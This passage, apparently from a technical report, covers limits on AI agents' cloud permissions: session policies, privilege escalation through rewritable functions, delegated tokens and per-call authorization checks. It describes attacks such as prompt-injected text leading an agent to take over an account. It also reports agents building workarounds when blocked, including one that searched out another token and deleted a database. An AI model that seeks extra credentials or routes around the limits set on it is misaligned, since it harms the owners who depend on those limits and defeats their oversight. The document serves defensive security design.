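Effective permissions = [(Role's policy ∪ Resource's policy) ∩ Boundary ∩ Session policy ∩ Organization-wide policies] − Explicit denials

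The organization-wide policies are the service control policies and resource control policies. A ceiling that nobody has set drops out of the formula.

An agent on AWS usually works in a role session, and the permissions boundary and session policy don't cap everything a session can be granted (AWS, 2025). If a bucket's own policy grants access to the role, both still limit that access. Neither does if the bucket's policy names the particular session, or if it allows everyone and then uses a condition to narrow access to the role. Organization-wide policies apply in all these cases.

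Suppose a session policy lists three buckets, and the policy on a fourth bucket, which holds payroll data, grants that session access by name. The agent can then read all four, although an administrator who looked only at the session policy would count three. An explicit denial overrides every grant, so a limit that must hold without exception should deny the forbidden actions rather than leave them out.

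Some resources have stricter rules than the formula. A role's trust policy and an encryption key's policy must themselves allow access, even if the requesting principal's own policy already grants it.

### The shared agent in a narrower session

The shared agent's role lists 52 permissions, but the agent can reach all 5,000 actions in the account because one of the 12 functions it can update has the power to edit permissions. Suppose the software that runs the agent attaches a session policy for each task. For a reporting task, the policy lets the agent read 3 of the 40 buckets and update no functions. For a deployment task, it lets the agent update a single function, whose role can only write to one log.

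The reporting session has no edge to another principal, so its reach is the 3 reads. The deployment session has one edge. The agent can rewrite the function and, through it, write to the log, so its reach is 2 actions.

| Session | Permissions in the session | Reach |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No session policy | 52 | 5,000 |
| Reporting | 3 | 3 |
| Deployment of the function that writes to a log | 1 | 2 |
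| Deployment of the function that sets up staff accounts | 1 | 5,000 |

Both deployment sessions allow a single update, but if that update is to the staff-account function, the agent can still take over the account. The session policy caps only requests the agent itself sends, not those a rewritten function sends under the function's own role. A boundary on the agent's role has the same limitation, so capping the listed permissions can fail even when the list is very short.

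To close this route, the administrator also has to cap the function's role, for example with a boundary that lets it create standard staff accounts but not edit anyone else's permissions. A service control policy covers both the agent and the function. It is also harder for an agent to remove, because the central team manages it from outside the account, while an agent that gains control of permissions inside the account might delete a boundary there. If such a policy blocked 200 of the account's 5,000 actions, such as deleting backups, the agent could use at most 4,800.

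Narrower sessions also reduce what requesters gain. If the three reporting buckets include the analyst's two, the analyst's gain in a reporting task falls from 4,998 actions to 1. The analyst still gains that one action because the session policy depends on the task, not on who requested it. An outsider whose text reaches the agent during a reporting task gains 3 actions instead of 5,000.

These figures assume that the agent cannot get out of its session. On AgentCore Runtime, the agent's code can use the execution role to assume another role with a session policy attached. If commands written by the model can also use the execution role, they may be able to assume the other role again without the policy, which would return the agent's reach to 5,000. The code that chooses the session policy should therefore keep its credentials where the model's commands cannot use them.

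### Designing for an acceptable scope of harm

AWS tells customers to consider how much damage an agent could do outside its intended use and to design its permissions around the damage they could accept, instead of starting from what the agent needs, as least privilege does. AWS reasons that reviewers can list every call an ordinary program will make by reading its code, but an agent's code shows only which tools are available, not how the model will use them.

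The two tests can lead to different results. Suppose an agent has to delete old files from a bucket that also holds the only copies of a company's invoices. Least privilege would allow the deletion permission because the task needs it, but losing the invoices would be unacceptable. AWS does not rule out such permissions, but asks customers to consider which resources the permissions cover and what safeguards exist. The company could move the old files to a separate bucket so the agent can do its job without being able to delete invoices.

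Customers can limit an agent's permissions more precisely if they write its code. They can then set a new session policy before each tool call and give each MCP connection separate credentials, so that a tool for looking up prices never has the permissions of a tool for editing databases.

Users can only configure a ready-made assistant, so the caps have to be in place before it starts, for example as a boundary on the role it uses. A company can regain some control by running its own MCP server, which assumes a role the company chooses. However, an assistant that can run shell commands may bypass the server and use the developer's credentials directly. A cap on the developer's role would still apply, so it is more dependable than a cap in the server's code.

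### Short-lived credentials and separate identities

Permissions also need to expire. *Lingering Authority* (2026) uses its title phrase for access that outlasts the subtask that justified it. In its example, a coding agent changes a setting in one file and then has to update another to match. The paper's system, PORTICO, grants access to the second file for that step and then revokes it. It refuses access to an unrelated notes file, even if the agent gives a plausible reason.

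Cloud credentials usually expire at a set time, not when a task ends. If a task takes 5 minutes and its credential lasts an hour, the agent has 55 minutes of access it no longer needs. That is plenty of time for an attack. The intruder of November 2025 obtained an administrator's keys in eight minutes, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

Expiry is more useful against theft. The stranger who took METR's key spent credits for three weeks, although the dashboard was open for only several days. If each key had lasted an hour, the stranger would have needed to keep getting new ones from the agent, and the spending would have stopped soon after the dashboard closed.

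Unit 42 reports that Google suggests replacing its default identity with the customer's own service account. This lets the customer choose the account's permissions but doesn't limit them automatically, so a customer who grants access to every bucket is little better off than before. If several agents share the account, it also needs every permission that any of them needs.

### The Five Eyes guidance

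The most official advice on agents' privileges is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026). Australia's cyber security center wrote it with five other agencies from the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The US cybersecurity agency announced its release on 1 May 2026 (CISA, 2026).

The agencies call strict adherence to least privilege critical. In one of their scenarios, an organization gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and checks its permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a low-risk tool the agent uses, then uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent took the actions.

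Their recommendations on privilege are specific:

- Limit each agent to the resources, operations and period that its task requires.
- Issue credentials for high-impact actions only at the time they are needed.
- Replace long-lived secrets with credentials that expire when the job is complete.
- Narrow privileges for each subtask, and revoke any extra rights as soon as it ends.
- Prohibit agents from modifying their own privileges.

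The ban on modifying privileges, if read literally, would not protect the shared agent's account. The agent has no permission to edit its own policy, but it can rewrite a function that has that permission. Organizations would have to apply the ban to everything the agent can reach.

The agencies also say that organizations should never give agents broad or unrestricted access, and should use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. This would exclude many agents that administer cloud accounts. But the same document describes controls for privileged actions, so the agencies evidently expect some organizations to use agents for riskier tasks. The agencies do not explain how to work out the minimum access an agent needs, or measure how much their recommendations reduce harm.

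### Whether anyone can predict what an agent needs

The main objection to narrow permissions is that nobody knows in advance what a general-purpose agent will need. A narrow grant stops it partway through a task, so somebody broadens the grant and leaves it broad. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, give the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. In every repository its user can access, one common kind of token lets the assistant use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write. It needs only two read-only tools to summarize the open issues in one repository. A narrower token would be enough for that, but the next task may be to fix a failing build, which requires write access.

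Asking a person to approve every extension doesn't solve the problem, because people tend to say yes. Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts.

It is easier to predict which permissions an ordinary program needs. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) presents PrivLess, a tool that reads the source code of cloud functions, finds every call to a cloud service, and compares the permissions those calls require with the ones the developer granted. This would not work on an agent with a general-purpose tool, because the model chooses the calls at run time.

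An agent's permissions could also be based on its past activity. *Secure IAM on AWS with Multi-Account Strategy* (2025) describes an AWS service that generates a policy from an identity's recent activity, and warns that the policy may be too strict. For agents it may also be too loose, because the activity log includes files the agent opened but didn't need. For example, an agent might open five files to find a fact that it could have found by opening just one of them.

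*PRISM* (2026) tries to distinguish the tools an agent needs from those it uses out of habit by removing tools and measuring how the chance of completing the task changes. It then trains a model to predict which tools matter, and these predictions were 88.7% accurate. The method cut the permissions in each role by 78.3%, with a task success rate of 78.2%. An attack's potential damage fell to 15.9% of what it would be with full permissions.

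The objection is stronger against exact grants than against ceilings, because an exact grant requires someone to predict what each task will need, while a ceiling only requires them to decide what the agent must never do. Removing the staff-account function from the shared agent's permissions cuts the number of actions it can take from 5,000 to 81, without anyone having to predict which reports it will compile. The trade-off is harder for the remaining 81 actions, because each further cut might block legitimate work.

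### How narrower permissions affect task success

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured this drawback most clearly in *Permission Denied*. They ran 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks, three times each, under three sets of rules. The strictest rules removed administrator rights, limited network access to a list of approved sites and made most of the file system read-only.

Under these rules, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its running cost rose, by 16% to 167%. Seven tasks became impossible because they required something the rules prohibited. On the other 82, the average success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%.

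Most of this loss came from tasks whose standard solution broke the rules.

| Tasks | Success without restrictions | Success under the strictest rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 tasks whose standard solution still worked | 73.8% | 71.8% |
| 32 tasks that needed a different solution | 70.3% | 54.5% |

The two-point drop on the 50 tasks could be noise, so caps that do not block the normal way of doing a task may have little effect on performance. An operator can also check in advance whether a known solution works under a proposed policy. But the caps tested were operating-system restrictions, identical for every task. Cloud permissions that an administrator fitted to each task might cause fewer failures.

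Davidovich and colleagues also found that blocked agents rarely gave up. The share of runs that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. In the two tasks they examined most closely, nearly all the extra cost came from agents building workarounds. This is a reason to remove stray credentials before narrowing an agent's role, since the PocketOS agent responded to a credential problem by searching for another token.

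Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested whether software can choose permissions from a description of the task. The data covered 600 tasks at a fictional company with 15 possible permissions, each weighted by risk. Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the tasks and used it to predict the permissions for the other 100. A fixed list for each department removed 27.9% of the risk-weighted exposure created by granting all 15 permissions every time. Adding the task predictions raised the reduction to 84.4%.

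However, 23% of the test tasks lost at least one permission they needed. If each task in a job independently had that chance of failure, a job of five tasks would finish without interruption 27% of the time (0.77⁵). Noyan had decided beforehand that the system would be ready for use if fewer than 10% of tasks lost a needed permission and its precision was at least 0.90, but no setting met both conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model, withheld a needed permission on 11% of tasks but granted an unneeded one on 42%. No agent performed the tasks, so the study measures permission errors rather than task completion.

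More capable models may be better at predicting which permissions a task needs, but extra reasoning alone may not help. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* asked models to write file permissions for 120 command-line tasks. Leading models often left out permissions the task needed and granted others it did not need. More reasoning made each model more consistent in its own kind of mistake. Results improved when a model first simulated the task to draft a broad policy and then reviewed each permission in it. Success on sensitive tasks rose by up to 15.8% for models that had granted too little, and attacks succeeded less often for every model tested.

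Training can also help agents grant narrower permissions. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) trained models on written procedures that specify the tools and files needed at each step. In the benchmark, a main agent chooses permissions for its sub-agents. For the larger of two models, precision rose from 59.9% to 73.3% for tool permissions and from 35.4% to 59.5% for file permissions. Task completion also rose, from 45.0% to 56.6%, which shows that precision and completion can improve together. The narrower permissions may not have caused the higher completion rate, because the training also taught the model how to do the tasks.

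Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model to use less of the authority it already had. On 500 new tasks, the share of runs it completed safely rose from 64.36% to 98.48%, while errors involving excess authority fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. Such training makes misuse less likely but leaves the agent's permissions unchanged, and Tu and Tu say it does not replace permission gates or sandboxing.

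None of these experiments narrowed an agent's permissions in a working cloud account. They make it plausible that companies can remove much of an agent's access with modest drawbacks, but the drawbacks in a particular account will depend on the agent's tasks and how well its permissions match them.

### Permissions that expand and contract

Parkinson and colleagues propose a compromise between narrow and broad grants. An agent starts with a small set of permissions and can borrow more, within limits its owner has set. Each borrowed permission expires and uses up part of a budget that refills over time. The agent sees how much of the budget an action would use before choosing it, so it can pick one that uses less or return access it no longer needs. A separate program enforces the limits and the budget, in case the agent ignores this information.

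The price rises with the power of the permission. In their example, reading has a weight of 1, writing 3 and administering 9. It also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination, such as holding sensitive data, reading untrusted text and being able to send data out or change something. The multiplier is

Multiplier = 1 ÷ (1 − share of the forbidden combination already present)

The multiplier is 1.5 when one of the three elements is present and 3 when two are. The enforcing program refuses any request that would combine all three. An element still counts after the permission behind it expires, because the agent may retain what it read.

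The proposal answers part of the objection because the owner only has to set outer limits, not predict every task. Parkinson and colleagues have not tested it, and they leave open whether agents would respond sensibly to the prices. The prices would also have to reflect how much access an action could give the agent. If updating the staff-account function were priced as an ordinary write, the shared agent could gain control of the whole account for the price of changing one file.

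## Acting with the requester's permissions

Even a narrow session policy let the analyst take one action through the agent that their own permissions did not allow, because the policy depended on the task and not on who requested it. On-behalf-of access makes the agent's permissions depend on the requester as well. The agent presents the requester's delegated authority together with its own identity, so a service can refuse anything the requester could not do alone.

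### Delegation and impersonation

The main standard for this is OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published in 2020. The standard, *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), distinguishes delegation from impersonation. If an agent impersonates the analyst, the services it contacts cannot tell the two apart. With delegation, the agent keeps its own identity, and services can see that it is acting for the analyst.

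| Arrangement | Whom the storage service sees | Whose permissions limit the agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared agent identity | The agent | The agent's |
| Impersonation | The analyst | The analyst's |
| On-behalf-of access | The analyst and the agent | Both, if the service checks both |

Impersonation also prevents the analyst from gaining permissions through the agent, since the agent can do only what the analyst can. But the agent's mistakes then appear in the service's logs as the analyst's, and the service cannot apply stricter rules to the agent than to the analyst. *AI Identity* argues that developers who use unmodified OAuth for agents end up with either impersonation or broad, permanent keys, and lose accountability in either case.

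### How token exchange works

Suppose the analyst asks the shared agent to summarize a file. The exchange involves an authorization server, the software that issues the company's tokens.

1. The analyst signs in and receives a token that identifies them. It can also include a statement that the agent may act for them.
2. The agent sends the authorization server the analyst's token and its own, and specifies the service and the scope it wants.
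3. The server checks both tokens and decides whether its policy permits this agent to act for this analyst.
4. The server issues a new token with the analyst as the subject and the agent as the actor. The token works only at the storage service, covers only the approved scope, and expires after a set time, which is an hour in the standard's example.
5. The agent sends the new token to the storage service, which checks what the analyst and the agent may do.

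The standard leaves much of this optional. An agent can send only the user's token, which results in impersonation. Even if the agent sends both tokens, the server may issue a token that omits the agent. When a token identifies both the user and the agent, the storage service can check in the last step that both have permission, but the standard does not require this because Jones and colleagues leave the trust model to each deployment.

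### Why the analyst's gain disappears

If every service does require permission from both, the requester can bring about only the actions that both lists contain:

With(requester, agent) = Alone(requester) ∩ Agent's permissions

An intersection cannot contain anything outside *Alone*, so subtracting *Alone* from it leaves nothing.

| Requester | Can do alone | Can do through the agent | Direct gain with a shared role | Direct gain with on-behalf-of access |
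| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Analyst | 2 reads | 2 reads | 50 | None |
| Colleague who can read every bucket | 40 reads | 40 reads | 12 | None |
| Engineer with the agent's permissions | 40 reads, 12 updates | 40 reads, 12 updates | None | None |

The full gain disappears too. Any chain of steps the agent can start in the analyst's session begins with a permission the analyst already has, so the analyst could follow it without the agent. The colleague can still use the agent to read all 40 buckets. Removing permissions from the shared role could not eliminate the analyst's gain and also keep the agent this useful to the colleague.

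### Every service has to enforce it

One service that accepts the agent's own credentials can undo this protection. Suppose the storage service checks the permissions of both the analyst and the agent, but the service that manages functions checks only the agent's. The analyst can then have the agent update any of the 12 functions, including the one that can edit permissions. The analyst's full gain goes back to 4,998 actions, even though storage access works as intended.

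AWS's *Propagate user authorization context in AI agents with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* shows how uneven enforcement can be within a single application. In its example, sales and finance staff share an agent that draws on three data sources:

- **A database.** The agent's own role cannot read the database. It can only exchange the user's signed token for credentials that last 15 minutes. AWS copies the user's department from the signed token into those credentials, and IAM refuses requests for another department's records.
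- **A document collection.** The agent's code adds a filter for the user's department to each search. IAM cannot check the filter, so an agent that omits it can search every department's documents. AWS suggests separate collections for customers who need stricter isolation.
- **Salesforce, a sales database run by another company.** AWS exchanges the user's token for one that Salesforce accepts, and Salesforce applies its own sharing rules.

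Whether the analyst can get documents beyond their own permissions therefore depends on the agent's code behaving correctly. The database check is more reliable but works by department, so an employee with access to only some of the department's records could still get the rest through the agent. The Salesforce exchange sends no token for the agent, so it counts as impersonation under the IETF's definitions, although AWS calls it on-behalf-of exchange. It still limits what the user can obtain, but Salesforce's records may not distinguish the agent from the employee.

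Many services do not reliably check even one identity, let alone two. *Delegation Without Trust* cites a survey by Zhou and colleagues of 7,973 live MCP servers on the internet, which found that more than 40% offered tools without authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in each.

### Delegation through several agents

An agent often passes part of its work to another agent, which needs some authority of its own to do that part. Suppose the engineer asks a planning agent for a report on three buckets, and the planning agent asks a chart agent to plot the figures from one of them.

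| Who holds the authority | If each step narrows it | If each agent forwards the engineer's token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Engineer | 40 reads, 12 updates | 40 reads, 12 updates |
| Planning agent | 3 reads | 40 reads, 12 updates |
| Chart agent | 1 read | 40 reads, 12 updates |

In the last column, somebody who takes over the chart agent can update the staff-account function and control the whole account. The rule that prevents this is

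Authority(step n + 1) ⊆ Authority(step n)

No agent in a chain of any length can exceed the engineer's authority as long as no step adds permissions. If one does, that guarantee fails for every agent after that step.

Token exchange can record such a chain by listing earlier actors inside the new token. But Jones and colleagues specify that a service must base its decision only on the token's main contents and the current actor, because earlier actors are listed just for information. The storage service therefore would not look up the planning agent's permissions when the chart agent sends a request. The planning agent's limit of three buckets applies only if the authorization server wrote it into the chart agent's token.

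*AIP* (2026) objects that under OAuth only the authorization server can narrow a token's permissions, so an agent has to go back to the server each time it delegates. An alternative is the macaroon, a token that lets any holder add restrictions but not remove them. The token exchange standard provides a place to record the original delegation chain, although *AIP* claims that the exchange leaves no such record. However, servers do not have to fill it in, and services must not use it to decide whether to grant access.

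Revocation is also harder in a chain. Exchanging a token does not link the new one to the old, so if the company cancels the engineer's token, the chart agent's token may keep working until it expires. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system called VERA that stores delegations as a graph and can remove a single link. A shared agent keeps its access as long as another independent path to it remains valid, so the engineer's departure need not stop the agent from working for the analyst.

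### The "Delegation Without Trust" study

*Delegation Without Trust*, dated 31 August 2026, by Panduranga Sai Varma Dantuluri and Jyotirmoy Sundi of the security company VotalAI, examines these gaps most directly. They assume that an attacker fully controls the model's output and ask whether the rest of the system still confines the agent to the authority delegated to it. From this they derive eight requirements, which they compare with the default settings of the agent-building toolkits LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and with MCP's authorization rules.

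| Requirement | Meaning | MCP's authorization rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traceable delegation | Every agent's authority leads back to a person's grant | Partial |
| Narrowing | Each delegation can only reduce authority | Absent |
| Bound credentials | A stolen token fails outside the program it was issued to | Partial |
| Short lifetime | Credentials expire quickly | Present |
| Rotation | Keys and secrets change automatically | Partial |
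| Revocation | A cancellation promptly reaches the services that enforce it | Partial |
| Audit | A tamper-evident record links each privileged action to its delegation chain | Absent |
| Enforcement outside the model | Infrastructure decides on access, not the model | Partial |

The three toolkits met none of the requirements by default. They are not presented as authorization systems, and developers can add these protections themselves. Dantuluri and Sundi ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, but assessed CrewAI and AutoGen by reading their code and MCP by analyzing its specification.

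They also reviewed nine identity and delegation standards and found that none met all eight requirements. Most of the parts existed, but no standard combined them to give each agent in a chain a token that is narrowed, short-lived, bound to that agent and enforced outside the model. Some of their ratings are debatable. In this second review, they rated MCP's rules as lacking rotation and revocation but partly covering audit, which contradicts their ratings in the first review.

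To show that the parts work together, Dantuluri and Sundi wrote a broker of about 160 lines of code that issues such tokens and checks every tool call. It resisted 11 attacks on its design and accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. Across 2,000 simulated delegations, a compromised sub-agent could perform 1.5 actions on average, compared with all 8,100 when every agent carried the same broad token. Each decision took about 2.6 microseconds, so speed is not a serious objection to the design.

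The contrast between 1.5 and 8,100 follows largely from the setup, because the comparison system gave every agent access to everything. The more useful finding is that the confined agent's access depended on its task and did not grow with the size of the environment. The simulation treated each action as a tool paired with a resource, so it did not capture actions that lead to further permissions, such as updating the staff-account function. Dantuluri and Sundi have not connected the broker to the toolkits or tested it with a live model. Their employer sells a product based on the same principles, and they have not released the broker's code.

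The claim that the broker blocks confused deputies holds only when an agent tries to use authority outside its delegated task. If an attacker gets the agent to do something the task already permits, the agent's token is valid and the broker allows the request.

### Injected text in an authorized session

The same limit applies to prompt injection, because the token identifies the user and not the stranger whose text the agent obeys. In the analyst's session, the stranger can still make the agent read the analyst's two buckets, so the stranger's gain falls from 52 direct actions to 2. In the engineer's session, the gain would not fall at all.

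AWS is right that its database design keeps a manipulated agent away from another department's records, but the agent can still misuse the records of the user's own department. Preventing this would require a rule like Buckley and Schroeder de Witt's, which depends on who wrote the text, and an on-behalf-of token does not carry that information.

### Requesters who are administrators

An administrator who can already perform all 5,000 actions gains no extra access through the agent, but on-behalf-of access does little to limit the damage from a mistake. The permissions that the administrator and the agent share still include updating the staff-account function, so the agent's own permission limit has to exclude that update.

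Pure impersonation would remove this protection, because the service would apply the administrator's permissions without the limit set for the agent. If Kiro had the engineer's full permissions, as the Financial Times reported, passing on the engineer's identity would not have prevented the outage.

### Jobs that run without a user

A scheduled job has no signed-in user whose token the agent can exchange. For background work, AWS's *Supported authentication patterns* recommends that the agent use its own credentials, with permissions an administrator has set in advance. Microsoft also recommends that an agent use its own identity for scheduled tasks and monitoring.

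This brings back the original problem on a smaller scale. If the nightly report needs all 40 buckets, anyone who can edit the job's instructions can make it read any of them. Anyone who can open the finished report may also learn things from buckets they cannot read. The company has to control who can change the job and who receives the results, because the cloud checks only the agent's permissions.

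The agent could instead use a refresh token, a credential for obtaining new access tokens, to keep using a person's authority after they leave. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* describes this for background work. The job stays within that person's permissions, but the access may outlast the reason for granting it.

*AI Identity* describes another option, CIBA (Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication), in which the agent's request for access triggers a prompt on the user's phone or other registered device. The identity provider issues a token only if the user approves. The job has to wait for an answer, so CIBA works better when the user is away from the computer than when they are asleep.

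### Work that needs more than the user has

Suppose the analyst needs the company's average salary but is not allowed to open the payroll bucket. On-behalf-of access correctly blocks the read, so the analyst cannot finish the work. Giving the analyst access to the bucket would solve this, but it would also expose every salary.

A better solution is a small service that has its own permission to read the bucket and returns only the average. The service gives the analyst some extra access, but the company has chosen exactly what, as it did with the help desk that resets passwords. The service has to limit which groups the analyst can ask about, because the average for a group of one is that person's salary.

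### Whether agents should have identities of their own

Vendors and researchers disagree about whether an agent should be a separate principal or only a delegate of the person using it. Those who favor a separate identity argue that an agent is neither a person nor an ordinary program. Google Cloud contrasts traditional service accounts, which run predictable programs, with agents that choose their tools and sometimes work autonomously. Separate identities let a company see which agent made a mistake, disable it without locking out its user, and give it fewer permissions than a person has. Inside IT's *AWS will KI-Agenten von der Leine lassen* reports that AWS presented IAM for Agents as an alternative to letting agents use an employee's permissions.

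The argument against giving an agent its own permissions is that everyone who can direct the agent gains those permissions, as with a shared agent. Google Cloud's *AI Agent Authenticator* calls the use of an agent's own identity problematic for agents in Gemini Enterprise, the company's workplace AI product, because they work closely with a user, like assistants. Delegation also lets a company reuse its existing access rules instead of writing a policy for what the agent may see about each employee. In an AWS example, an employee asks an agent for her benefits summary, and the personnel application returns only her data because it applies the same policy as when she logs in directly.

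These positions conflict less than they seem to, because an agent can have an identity without having permissions of its own. On-behalf-of access requires the agent to have an identity, since without one it becomes impersonation. The agent's own policy can then be used only to limit the permissions users delegate to it. Matt Garman, the chief executive of AWS, takes a similar view. He wrote in November that an agent working for an employee should inherit at most the employee's permissions, and that many jobs call for fewer, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want From A.I. Agents* (2026).

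The disagreement is therefore about whether agents should hold permissions that nobody delegated for the request. Scheduled jobs need these permissions. When a user is present, the argument for using only delegated permissions is stronger, because standing permissions create the privilege gain and an agent can have the benefits of a separate identity without them.

### What the large clouds offered in late 2026

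All three large clouds supported both approaches by late 2026, but not for the same resources.

| Cloud | Acting for a user | Acting as itself |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AWS | Token exchange through AgentCore Identity, or separate user consent for each service | Execution role or the agent's own OAuth credentials |
| Google Cloud | User consent for external tools such as code-hosting sites | Agent identity, the listed method for Google Cloud's own services |
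| Microsoft | Token exchange through its identity service, Entra ID | The agent's own identity, or a user account created for the agent |

AWS added token exchange on 30 April 2026. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Identity now supports On-Behalf-Of (OBO) token exchange* (2026) says that users previously had to consent separately for each protected resource. On 29 November, AWS released a preview of IAM Credential Broker, which obtains credentials for outside systems. An agent acting for a user can use only that user's permissions in those systems, according to ITmedia's *アプリごとの「OAuth再実装」は不要に*. The user approves access once, and the broker renews the tokens in the background.

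For AWS's own control plane, the closest equivalent is the AWS MCP Server, which acts with the user's existing permissions. People can now connect agents to it with their normal AWS login, according to TheNote's *OAuth support for the AWS MCP*, a copy of an AWS notice. The person who logs in gains no extra permissions through the agent, but this arrangement is closer to impersonation than to a token with two identities.

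Google Cloud lists user-delegated access for external tools and the agent's own authority for Google Cloud services. An agent that administers a project this way uses its own permissions, no matter who makes the request. When an agent acts for a user, Google's logs show both the agent's identity and the user's. A separate agent identity also requires some upkeep, because deleting an agent leaves its grants in the policy, and a replacement needs new grants even if its code is identical.

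Microsoft's version follows the exchange described above fairly closely. Agents cannot show a consent prompt, so an administrator must approve the delegated permissions in advance. Microsoft also lets an agent have its own user account, which can have a mailbox. The account's permissions belong to the agent, not the requester, so people who share the agent can gain access through it that they don't have themselves.

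Microsoft's Conditional Access policies (rules about when an identity may obtain access) that target agents do not apply when an agent acts on a user's behalf, because the user is the subject, according to Entra Diff, a site that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation. An administrator could easily overlook this and assume that such a policy restricts everything the company's agents do, when it covers only their autonomous work.

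### Standards

Large companies run agents on several clouds, and the Forrester analyst Madelein van der Hout told Observer that the industry has not fully solved how to govern them together. A delegation chain that crosses from one provider to another works only if both providers represent the agent and the user the same way.

In *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, McGuinness (2026) argues that existing specifications do not ensure this, and that companies use their own conventions instead. He proposes a token that separately identifies the registered application, the person who authorized the action and the party carrying it out. The proposal is an individual draft, not an adopted standard. This version was submitted to the IETF in April and was due to expire on 1 November.

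The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public in February how systems should handle on-behalf-of delegation and link an agent's identity to a person's. They also asked how to decide whether a user may see an answer that an agent has assembled from several sources, since checking each read separately cannot settle this. NIST plans a demonstration project to build working examples from commercial products, and a practice guide. The project was still in planning on 10 November, when Galluzzo (2026) reported in a conference session, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, that the paper had drawn more than 600 responses.

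## Checking each action outside the model

On-behalf-of access cannot stop a stranger's text from leading the agent to update the staff-account function during the engineer's session, because both the engineer and the agent have permission to update functions. Preventing this requires a check that can refuse that particular update. Per-call authorization is such a check. It decides outside the model whether each action may run with its actual arguments.

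### Tool selection, format checks and authorization

An operator can choose which tools the agent sees, and the software around the model can check that a tool call is well formed, but neither check establishes that the individual call is authorized. For example, if the shared agent has a tool for updating functions, a well-formed call to update the staff-account function would pass both checks even if the requester isn't allowed to make that change.

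| Check | Question | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tool selection | Does the agent have a tool for updating functions? | Passes |
| Format check | Does the call name a function and supply code for it? | Passes |
| Per-call authorization | May the agent make this update, to this function, for this requester and task? | Depends on the policy, which can refuse it |

*Agentao* (2026) describes software for running agents inside other applications. The software separates registering a tool, which makes it visible to the model, from authorizing a particular use of it. In read-only mode, the software refuses to run any tool not marked as read-only, even if the model can see it. Hiding unneeded tools is still worthwhile, but it does little to restrict an agent with one general-purpose tool.

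The cloud's own permission check also takes place outside the model and examines a concrete request. But *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* argues that this check determines only whether an agent can call an API, not whether a specific call is authorized for this task on behalf of this user. Software closer to the agent can check that if it has information about the user and the task.

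### Complete mediation

A check is useful only if requests cannot bypass it. Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 paper, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, calls this principle complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The system must therefore reliably identify the source of each request. The rule applies during startup, recovery and maintenance as well as normal operation.

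They were also skeptical of programs that save time by reusing earlier decisions, because permissions can change in between. Suppose a program approves an agent's updates to a harmless function and stores that approval. If an administrator later gives the function a role that can edit permissions, the stored approval lets the agent take over the account.

Complete mediation is hard to achieve with an agent that has several ways to act. A check inside the function-updating tool never runs if the agent sends the same update from a shell with the same credentials. A check covers only the actions that pass through it. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) confirmed this by comparing the records of several controls with what the operating system observed. In the PocketOS deletion, the agent sent its request directly to Railway with a token it had found, so a check inside a database tool would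 not have stopped it.

The best place for a check therefore depends on a trade-off between how many requests it covers and how much information it has about the task. The cloud's permission check covers every request to the cloud's interfaces but has little information about the task, while a check beside the agent can use much more of that information but may cover only some of the requests.

### What agent toolkits check by default

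In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the public source code of three widely known toolkits: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, which are general toolkits for building agents, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. Mellafe Zuvic examined whether, when the model proposes a tool call, each toolkit checks the argument values against a policy before running the call, and refuses the call if the check fails.

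| Toolkit | What it checks by default | What it leaves to the developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LangChain and LangGraph | That the tool exists and, in common cases, that the arguments have the right format | Whether the values are permitted |
| LlamaIndex | That the tool exists | Whether the values are permitted |
| Stripe Agent Toolkit | That the operation is on a fixed list and within the Stripe key's scope | Whether this amount, customer or payment is permitted |

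None of the three had the check by default. Developers who want it, or who want a person to confirm calls, have to build that in themselves. LangChain also lets developers attach code that observes each call, but that code cannot reliably block the call.

Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap by giving LangChain a prepared model output that proposed changing a merchant's payout account to an attacker's. LangChain made the change in a mock payment system, and a companion test with LlamaIndex had the same result. These tests show how the toolkits handle a harmful call, but because the output was prepared in advance, they don't measure how often a model proposes one.

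The audit reports no security vulnerability in the toolkits. Their developers can reasonably argue that they could not supply a complete policy, because they cannot know which accounts a merchant uses. They could, however, make the toolkits refuse to run any tool that changes something until the developer using the toolkit has supplied a policy. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended this kind of default because people quickly notice when legitimate access is blocked by mistake but may not notice when improper access is allowed. The audit covered particular versions of the public code and did not cover Stripe's remote server, which may have further checks.

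### Whether better models make such checks unnecessary

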